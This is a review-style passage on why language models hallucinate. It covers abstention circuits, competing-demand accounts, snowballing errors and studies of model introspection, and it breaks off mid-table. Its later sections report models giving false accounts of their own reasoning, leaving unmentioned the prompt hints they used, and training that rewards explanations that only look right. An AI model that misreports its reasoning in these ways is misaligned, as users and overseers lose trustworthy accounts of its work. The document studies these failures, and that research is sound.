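Removing the models' commitment-promoting components made them answer more often, although it should have made them abstain more often. It also made them much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that these components sustain that ability. Removing the abstention-promoting components barely affected this ability, so the late correction seems more to suppress answering in general than to detect missing answers.

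Strengthening the components supports this reading. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting ones by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they wrongly declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. (The starting figures also show that the models were not simply too eager to answer, since they declined nearly a third of the questions they should have attempted.)

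Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the outputs of the circuit's individual components to predict whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components from outside the circuit gained almost nothing, so the circuit contains useful information that is lost in the model's own decision.

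Most of the gain came from answering more questions. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the published figures imply that false answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. This supports the idea that models make poor use of what they compute, but it is weaker evidence that better control would remove most hallucinations.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on these benchmarks, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. It was a poor fit for the task because a model that declines to answer ten times in a row has an entropy of 0, the same as one that gives the right answer ten times in a row.

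Nguyen and colleagues also found circuits in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The policy improved these models' decisions by an average of 6.3 points on two benchmarks it had not seen in training. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models. A leading model that rarely guesses may already have a much stronger connection between its internal signals and its answers.

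### Unanswerable questions and unknown facts

The benchmarks in the circuit study contain questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A question about an obscure sculptor's birthday, however, has an answer, and nothing in its wording shows that the model doesn't know it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A model could be good at noticing that a passage omits a fact and still be unable to tell which facts it learned in training.

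Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested models on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after training ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about later events. It answered all 153 questions about obscure facts, getting 51 right and 102 wrong. It seems to abstain because a question mentions a recent year, not because it lacks the answer.

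Kazei also checked whether classifiers trained on hidden states were only picking up clues in the questions. These classifiers predicted whether Qwen would decline or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier that used only information about the question. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points. The hidden states therefore contain extra information, but for Qwen it mostly reflected that the model was about to begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", which signals a coming abstention rather than ignorance itself.

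Predicting whether an answer would be *right* was harder, and the models differed greatly. On the PopQA question set, the hidden state added 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain this, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8. Kazei's preferred explanation is that Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar. If so, a useful signal of ignorance may come partly from post-training, and some models may have very little of it.

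Pushing Qwen's hidden state along a refusal direction made nearly all of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, had about the same effect. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how the answer opens but has little effect on whether the model can recall the fact.

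Qwen answers by default and abstains only when something triggers it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and answers when that refusal is suppressed. A weak trigger in Qwen and a wrongly suppressed refusal in Haiku would both produce a hallucination, but developers would have to fix them differently.

It is less clear whether models have a distinct internal marker for invention. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions in hidden states associated with making up facts about unknown names, and changed models' behaviour by steering along them. Kazei searched 32,768 features in Qwen3-1.7B and found none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most strongly associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question and the format of the answer.

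## Can competing demands on an answer explain what gets invented?

Most invented answers fit the question well. ChatGPT's wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for instance, was believable and in the right field. Multi-constraint accounts explain this by treating an answer as a compromise. The answer has to suit the request, read well, agree with what the model has already written and fit the facts. The model can give a false answer if it meets the other demands well enough.

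"Multi-constraint account" is a label for a family of ideas, not the name of a published theory. The ideas come from research on neural networks and human memory, most of it decades older than chatbots.

### Memory and belief as compromises

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are so much better than computers at tasks like recognising objects in a natural scene or recalling information that suits the context. Their approach used networks of many simple units that influence one another at the same time.

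Such a network can interpret an ambiguous sentence such as "the pen is in the bank", an example from Thagard and Verbeurgt's *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). One unit stands for each meaning of "pen" and "bank". Links between meanings that fit together, such as the writing implement and the financial institution, or the animal enclosure and the riverside, make their units strengthen each other. Links between rival meanings of the same word make their units suppress each other. The units adjust until their activity settles, and the meanings that are still active form the interpretation.

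James McClelland applied this approach to false memories in a chapter of *Memory distortion* (Schacter and Coyle, 1995). His later chapter, *Memory as a Constructive Process*, compares remembering to the work of an archaeologist who rebuilds a dinosaur from bones found near each other. Some may belong to another animal, and the archaeologist fills in missing parts from knowledge of similar dinosaurs. On this theory, the brain keeps no separate record of each experience. Each experience slightly changes the connections between neurons, and many other experiences have changed the same connections. So if someone hears "dog" in one sentence and "bone" in another, they may later recall words from both sentences together. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* drew on this work for a framework that also covers confabulation.

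A language model also stores what it has learned in connections. But McClelland thinks people have two learning systems. A slow one picks up general patterns through many small adjustments, and a fast one, which depends on the hippocampus, can store an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's name, after one meeting. Pretraining resembles the slow system. A learner with only the slow system would know what birthdays look like long before it knew any particular person's birthday. The singleton theorems predict roughly this pattern of errors.

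The philosopher Paul Thagard extended the idea from memories to beliefs. Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, proposed that people accept a hypothesis if it coheres better overall than its competitors, and built a program called ECHO that applied this rule to cases such as Darwin's argument against creationism. Thagard and Verbeurgt later made the definition exact. A positive constraint links two claims that fit together, such as a hypothesis and an observation it explains. Accepting both claims satisfies it, and so does rejecting both. A negative constraint links two claims that conflict, and accepting exactly one of them satisfies it. The most coherent set of beliefs is the one that maximises

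W = total weight of the satisfied constraints

Suppose the lawn and the street are both wet. Rain would explain both, but a sprinkler would explain only the lawn. That gives three positive constraints (rain and lawn, rain and street, sprinkler and lawn) and one negative constraint, between rain and the sprinkler. If each has a weight of 1, accepting the rain and both observations while rejecting the sprinkler scores 3 out of 4. But accepting only the sprinkler, and denying that anything is wet, also scores 3, because rejecting both claims in a positive constraint satisfies it.

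Thagard's theory deals with this by giving observations some acceptability of their own. If accepting each observation adds 1, the rain story scores 5 and the denial still scores 3. The true story scores higher here only because the evidence is given extra weight.

### Scoring an invented citation

For language models, the common form of these accounts is

total(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + w₃s₃(a) + …

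where each s is candidate answer a's score on one demand, and each w is the weight of that demand. The candidate with the highest total wins.

Suppose a user asks for a paper on an obscure topic and the model knows of none. The scores in this table are made up for illustration. (Consistency doesn't matter yet, because the model hasn't written anything.)

| Candidate | Fit to request | Fluency | Fit with facts | Total, equal weights | Total, facts doubled |
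| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented citation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

With equal weights the model invents a paper, and with double weight on facts it abstains, switching at a weight of about 1.4. The outcome also depends on which candidate answers are available. "I don't know of a paper, but these two journals cover the topic" might score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 if the journals are real, which would beat both other answers under either set of weights.

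If competing demands explain what gets invented, inventions should keep the form the user asked for. A made-up citation that didn't look like a citation would meet the request less well without being any more accurate. Most hallucinations do keep the requested form, but next-word prediction explains this equally well, since a model trained on many citations learns their format.

A more distinctive prediction is that a new demand can cause fabrication even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Suppose facts have double weight, so the model abstains, but the user now insists on an author, a title and a year. If an invented citation scores 1.0 on this extra demand and "I don't know" scores 0, the citation totals 3.4 and "I don't know" totals 2.9, so the model invents a paper. The singleton rate of the training data can't explain this change, because only the prompt is different.

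The account also predicts that models will build on their early errors. Once a model has written something false, later sentences have to be consistent with it, and further falsehoods may fit it better than a correction would.

### More demands, same knowledge

Some experiments described earlier fit the prediction that new demands cause fabrication. In Simhi and colleagues' study, a child's request for help led models to give wrong answers to some questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Kim and colleagues instead relaxed a demand by inviting models to say "I don't know", which made persistent confident errors much rarer.

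Neither experiment measured how strong the competing demands were. The child's request might simply have distracted the models. A study of fake citations, described later, provides more direct evidence on whether added requirements increase fabrication.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test to distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in which a stronger association overrides what the model knows. In their theory, a model can follow a familiar association instead of giving the answer the prompt supports if that association was much more common in the training text. One part of the test asks about scientists who are easy to confuse with one another, and adds separate factual questions about them. If a model answers the factual questions correctly but still confuses the scientists, missing knowledge is a poor explanation.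 The other part sets everyday tasks in which an obvious shortcut breaks a condition stated in the prompt.

### Errors that snowball

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues tested whether models defend their mistakes. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through the steps, such as whether a given number is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". When that answer was wrong, they went on to justify it, for example by listing factors of a prime number. When asked about these false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

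This is good evidence for the prediction. The models could identify the factors as wrong, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why they listed them. The first error probably has a simpler cause: the models had to answer before doing the calculation.

Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a similar weakness in a simple method for finding coherent beliefs, which considers claims one at a time and never revises its earlier decisions. If the sprinkler comes first, the method accepts it and then has to reject the rain, although rain explains more. A language model also works in order and can't delete what it has written, so reasoning before answering should help. Zhang and colleagues found fewer errors when they told the models to think step by step.

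In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui compared how often 14 models corrected an error in their own text and the same error in a user's message. They were much worse at correcting their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui suggests that the models had seen few training examples of writers correcting their own mistakes. If so, the models may continue from an error because writers usually do so in the training text, and a separate demand for consistency adds little to the explanation.

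### False premises and "coherence engines"

Sometimes the first error is in the question. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, consider a user who says that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may reply with a fluent account of how Galileo's telescope shaped Aristotle's cosmology, although Aristotle lived about 1,900 years earlier. Yet the same model often gives the correct dates if the user asks when each man lived.

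A multi-constraint account easily explains this. The prompt requires an explanation of the influence, and a reply that rejects the premise doesn't provide one. But Ackermann and Emanuilov offer the example as an argument and did not measure how often the mistake happens. They also accept that leading models are now less likely to make this particular mistake.

One explanation for what gets invented is that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, are "coherence engines" with no requirement to produce true statements. Each new word has to fit the words before it, training rewards text that resembles human writing, and post-training favours complete and polished answers.

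In the terms used above, this sets the weight on facts to zero. That is too low, because training on mostly true text favors true statements even without a separate check for truth. Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that the architecture gives a model no option to decline. The model does have to produce another word, but its next words can be "I don't know".

### Do hallucinations make better stories?

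Sui and colleagues propose that one of the demands is for a good story. In *Confabulation*, they define confabulation as an impulse to arrange information into a self-consistent narrative, even if that means making up the missing details. To test this, they trained a classifier to distinguish stories from other text, using posts from Reddit. Its estimate of the probability that a text is a story served as a "narrativity" score, which they calculated for answers in three sets of dialogues:

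| Benchmark | Who wrote the hallucinated answers | Hallucinated | True |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated answers scored higher in all three datasets. The gap is about half a standard deviation in the first two but about a tenth in HaluEval, the only one in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinations. The FaithDial result is about people embellishing their answers. Its "true" group also includes generic and uncooperative replies, which probably don't read much like stories whether or not they are true.

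The evidence on coherence is weaker still. Sui and colleagues found that answers with higher narrativity tend to be more coherent, but narrativity accounts for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 1 is a perfect fit). They don't report directly comparing the coherence of hallucinated and true answers. So hallucinations may be slightly more story-like than true answers, but this study doesn't establish that a demand for coherence produces them.

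### Many instructions at once

If demands compete, meeting one should make it harder to meet another. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with between 1 and 12 instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program checked whether each instruction was followed. Given one instruction, the models followed it 71% of the time. Given eight, they followed each instruction 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, followed all its instructions less than half the time once it was given seven.

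(If each instruction had an independent 41% chance of success, a model would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual figure is higher at least partly because it combines strong models, which sometimes follow all eight, with weak ones that almost never do.)

The pattern of failures counts against direct competition between instructions. If two instructions competed, answers that followed one would tend to break the other, so their results would be negatively correlated. Vasileva found this for only one of 601 pairs. The average correlation was slightly positive, at 0.067, mainly because some instructions depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that involves the sentence count.

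Each extra instruction did, however, reduce the average success rate per instruction to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva ruled out the possibility that longer lists simply contained harder instructions. So models have more trouble with each demand as the number grows, but they don't seem to trade particular demands against each other.

None of this shows that models give up truth when demands compete. The program checked features such as letters, word counts and paragraphs, so an essay full of invented facts could have passed. The study's results also might not apply to truth, because making something up is often the easiest way to satisfy a request for specific details.

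### Four properties of a good answer

Perhaps some questions have no answer that meets every reasonable demand. Karpowicz (2025) tries to prove a result of this kind in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. His example is a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about how they ended. It could respond only that it has no information about the outcome, which leaves out the information it does have. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or claim to have no information at all. Or it could report the information it has and add that this doesn't include the outcome, which Karpowicz says may disappoint the user.

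The theorem treats parts of the model as bidders in an auction. A bidder might be an attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. Each part reports what it knows and receives a payment or charge that depends on all the reports. Karpowicz wants four properties to hold together:

- Truthfulness: no part can gain by misreporting its knowledge, whatever the others report.
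- Conservation: the payments and charges add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets this as a ban on confidence that the parts did not supply.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

He proves that they can't all hold if the parts "contest" the relevant knowledge, which roughly means that all the parts share some relevant fact.

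A simplified case with two parts shows why. A known result about auctions, the Green–Laffont theorem, fixes most of each part's payment if truthfulness and optimality hold. The rest is an adjustable amount that can't depend on the part's own report. For the payments to add up to zero, the two adjustable amounts have to cover a total, Ω, that here equals the value of the facts revealed. One amount depends only on the first part's report and the other only on the second's, so they can cover Ω in every case only if

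Ω(both reveal) − Ω(only the first) − Ω(only the second) + Ω(neither) = 0

If the parts hold different facts worth 1 each, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the payments can balance. If both hold the same fact, revealing it twice adds nothing, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the payments can't balance.

This is hard to apply to a language model. Bidders may lie to serve their own interests, but training adjusts all the parts of a model together to reduce a single measure of error, so it isn't clear what an attention head could gain by misreporting. Karpowicz suggests that training penalties or attention could act as payments, but he doesn't test this, and he accepts that the theorem's assumption of independent knowledge is usually too strong for neural networks.

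Karpowicz also notes that the proof never uses participation, so the conflict is between the other three properties. He adds that the conflict disappears if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, or if some available answer can express all the relevant truth that the model could derive. The last answer about the trade talks seems to do that, so his own example may fall outside the theorem.

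Another version of the theorem uses probabilities and doesn't need independent knowledge. Suppose two parts of a model give a word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. If that word then occurs, a standard penalty for forecasts, −ln p, is 0.11 for one part and 2.30 for the other, or 1.20 on average. The penalty for the combined forecast is only 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.51 as excess confidence created by combining the parts. But 0.5 is a cautious forecast, and the difference is the same whether the word makes the sentence true or false. He agrees that it doesn't show that an answer is false. In his version for transformers, the size of the difference also depends on how one divides the model into parts.

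So the theorem identifies a possible tension in how a model combines information, but it doesn't predict how often the model will state falsehoods or which ones.

### Can researchers measure the weights?

The main objection to multi-constraint accounts is that freely chosen weights can fit almost any result. Researchers can set the weight on facts to 1 if the model invents a citation and to 2 if it abstains. When they choose the weights afterwards, the account rules out only answers that do worse than some rival on every demand. They can also restate competing accounts as claims about weights. The incentive account becomes the claim that training puts too much weight on the request, and the control-failure account becomes the claim that the model puts too little weight on an internal signal.

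To avoid this, researchers would have to estimate the weights on one set of questions and use them to predict behaviour on another. Because models choose their words partly at random, the prediction should be a probability. One natural form is

ln(P(invents) / P(abstains)) = total(invention) − total(abstention)

In the citation example, the difference is 0.3 with equal weights, so the model would invent a paper about 57% of the time when choosing between these two answers. Doubling the weight on facts makes the difference −0.5 and lowers the rate to 38%. The scores also need to be measured independently. For instance, people could rate how well each answer fits the request, and separate factual questions could establish what the model knows.

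Vasileva's benchmark suggests a way to estimate the weights. It tests which instruction a model breaks when it can't follow them all, and includes 444 impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". A version for facts could ask for three published papers on a topic that has only two. A model that invents the third gives more weight to the number requested than to accuracy, and varying the request would show how much more.

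In Hu and colleagues' theory, an association is strong because it was common in the training text. Researchers with access to that text could therefore get another estimate of an association's strength by counting how often it appears, before they test the model. They could also use the margin between answering and abstaining, which Nguyen and colleagues measured in the Commit-Abstain Circuit, to estimate how much each new demand pushes a model towards an answer.

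Similar work on people gives some reason to think that competing demands could explain what a model invents. Thagard and Verbeurgt cite experiments in which activation levels in coherence networks correlated strongly with people's confidence in explanations and stereotypes.

With the weights fixed, researchers could add a demand to new questions and compare the predicted increase in fabrication with the observed increase. They would also need a control prompt with an irrelevant instruction of the same length. If the control prompt increased fabrication just as much, longer prompts alone would explain the result, without competing demands.

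## Do models confabulate when they explain themselves?

A model can be wrong about itself as well as about the world. When asked how it reached an answer, a model usually gives a clear and sensible account, but that account can be false even when the answer is right. People also give false accounts of their own reasoning, and psychologists were studying this long before chatbots existed.

### False reasons in people

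In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said no.

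Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found something similar in a split-brain patient. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking hemisphere had not seen. Asked to explain, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that explains the person's behaviour using whatever information reaches it.

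In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once only about 13% of the time. Some of the reasons they gave could only apply to the wrong face. One participant said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of self-reports in language models, lists this effect, known as choice blindness, among the problems with asking any system to report on itself.

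In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People explain their judgements by looking for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. The philosopher Peter Carruthers applies this idea to self-knowledge in general. He holds that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use on others, and that they take the result for introspection because they don't notice themselves inferring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, contrast his view with theories of an inner sense.

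The theory allows for true reports. Someone who drops a plate after a loud bang will correctly blame the bang, as would anyone watching. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is about. A shopper might know that one pair felt softer without knowing that its position made it seem so. This objection reasonably limits the sceptical conclusion, but it doesn't show that people's reports about causes are reliable, and causes are what users want to know when they ask a model to explain itself.

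### Carrying the one

The Anthropic researchers who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 also traced how it adds 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens.

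In making this error, the model lacked information about its own processing rather than facts about the world, since it had the right sum and described a correct method. Pretraining text couldn't have supplied that information, because people wrote the text before the model existed. The text did contain many explanations of addition by people who carry the one, and a program that predicts text will tend to reproduce them. More text about arithmetic would presumably make the false account more likely.

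Models also leave out causes that appear in the prompt. To test this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a note giving the answer to a multiple-choice question, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models acknowledged the hints they used in only a minority of their written reasoning. In Anthropic's 2025 version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

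A lack of inner access can't be the whole explanation, because anyone reading the prompt could guess that the hint mattered. Imitation explains more, since worked solutions to exam questions argue from the subject matter and hardly any admit that the author saw the answer key. On the incentive account, training can reward an explanation for looking right, because a grader can check the final answer but usually can't check how the model reached it. A multi-constraint account also fits, since a textbook explanation suits the request and agrees with the answer, but it predicts little that imitation doesn't.

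The control-failure theory is more specific, and would apply if the model had usable information about the real cause but didn't use it in its explanation. To test that, researchers have to find out what a model can report about its own internal states.

### A second model as the onlooker

Some of what models report about themselves is true, but a true report doesn't have to come from introspection. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because its developers trained it to.

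In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not count a model's description of its creative writing process as introspection. They accept, as a minimal case of introspection, a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But erratic writing suggests a high temperature to any reader, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points to a later result in which a different model, given the same prompt and text, inferred the temperature just as well.

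We can therefore test a model's self-knowledge by comparing the model with an outsider who has the same evidence. Philosophers use the term privileged access for self-knowledge that such an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder's group trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, though it struggled to predict long outputs such as stories. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this advantage was missing on another task, where models' judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models show privileged access on a new benchmark, but that the ability doesn't transfer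 easily between tasks.

Accurate self-prediction also doesn't show that a model can explain its behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that a model may predict its behaviour by simulating it, in effect answering the hypothetical question and reporting the result. Claude could predict in this way that it would answer "95" without having any information about the two paths.

### Injected concepts

Another approach is to change a model's internal state without changing the text, then check whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's internal activity when the prompt mentioned a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity during a conversation unrelated to that word. In that conversation, he told the model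 that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- It is accurate, which Claude's account of its addition is not.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- The model doesn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state *as* its own state before putting it into words. (Lindsey has only indirect evidence on this one.)

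At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. Guessing is hard to accept as an explanation for these results. But Lindsey warns that the rest of a successful reply may be made up. In one example, the model correctly linked an injection to loudness or shouting, but nobody can verify its added description of the injection as "overly intense".

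Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models may be partly inventing even the concepts they name. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of the usable trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, but they weren't.

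The right guesses also came later in the reply than the wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, the model detected it about as often, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model registers that something is unusual and then fills in what it was, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Some of the detections may not be real, though, since at one setting a Qwen model under injection also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands.

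Singh and colleagues question whether the signal is about the model's inner state at all. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't separate the two cases. A general sensitivity to odd situations would produce this pattern. (A simple alarm that went off whenever internal activity was too strong could also detect many injections, and nobody would call that self-knowledge.)

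This is a strong objection to interpreting the detections as self-monitoring. It is weaker evidence that models can't introspect, and Singh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

### Present but unreported

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model reports with what its internal activity contains. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its processing of one of them and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal activity.

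| Stage of training | Classifier right | Model right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion tokens, very early in pretraining | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early model contained the information but couldn't report it. Even before any training, when the network's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. Such an alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so the finished model's success doesn't show that it could inspect something subtler, such as how it does addition.

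*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports experiments that injected a state associated with pain into trained models. The state changed the models' behaviour and remained detectable at the point where the answer forms, and the models could learn to name it without error. Yet across all the ways of asking, models that had not been taught to name the state hardly ever reported it more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

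These two results show that information can exist inside a model without reaching its self-reports, as the control-failure theory requires. They don't show that this happened in the addition case, because both states were artificial and nobody has shown that the model represents its own method of adding in a form it could put into words.

A model's self-reports also depend on the text in its context. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied injections, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting them. Giving it a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So the denials were partly false self-reports too. They may be another case of imitation, since people often write that AI has no inner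 life to report on.

### Do the report and the behaviour share a cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a test that works on natural reports about learned behaviour. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented customers, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for washing machines. Each customer's preferences were random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work out the answer from common sense.

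The model learned to choose according to the hidden preferences before it could accurately describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to give reports.

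Atkinson and colleagues built 32 matched pairs of models, in which one model described itself accurately and the other did not. They measured which of the newly trained components affected the models' choices and which affected their self-reports. The overlap between the two averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of influence. So in accurate models, the self-report tends to draw on the same stored preferences as the choice.

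The method distinguishes the two groups better than it classifies individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. Some accurate models had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", which give true reports through an unrelated process. A test of accuracy alone would not detect them. On Bernecker's account of memory, they would be like the man who was hypnotised into a true belief about his accident.

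### Agents that trust their own excuses

A false self-explanation does more damage when a model acts on it later. In a method called Reflexion, an AI agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model, in a text game about household chores. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed notes, the agent kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

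That result is suspiciously clean. Dixit and colleagues also say that these tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, and an agent looking for a tomato would be unlikely to deliver a mug. The researchers may have matched some notes to the wrong tasks.

In the other test, which doesn't depend on the matching, the agent repeated the 16 tasks with its notes erased before each attempt. It solved two on the first try, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes were at most a small part of its trouble. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes but still solved only two tasks.

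Dixit and colleagues blame the game's feedback, which showed that the agent had failed but not where, so asking the agent for the cause encouraged it to guess. After they wrote a program that listed the failed actions for the agent, 86% of notes named the right object and the agent solved three tasks. But the new prompt also restated the task, and that alone could explain why the notes named the right object.

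An agent that retrieves these notes resembles a patient with brain damage who acts on a false story, except that the agent did write the false content it remembers.

### An invented childhood

Chatbots also invent personal histories, though unlike an agent that misreports a past attempt, they have no real events to misreport. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026), the reasoning model described earlier invented a personal history on about 40% of turns when users invited it to share one, including pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood. The rate was still 22% with a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions don't fully account for the inventions.

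Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate at which it invented one from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated rule had no such effect. The instruction probably changed which kind of reply was acceptable, rather than teaching the model that it had never had a mother. This result fits imitation and a multi-constraint account much better than any theory based on missing facts. The inventions also appeared about as often in the model's reasoning as in its replies, so the reasoning gives no sign of a plan to deceive the user.

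### Good explanations, bad decisions

If a model's explanation guided its actions, better explanations should usually come with better results. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 adjust how a compiler translated programs, to make them run faster, and adjust the settings used to train a small neural network. Each time, the model had to explain the problem, predict which measurement would change and choose an action.

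| Job | Action improved the result | Explanation's prediction held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

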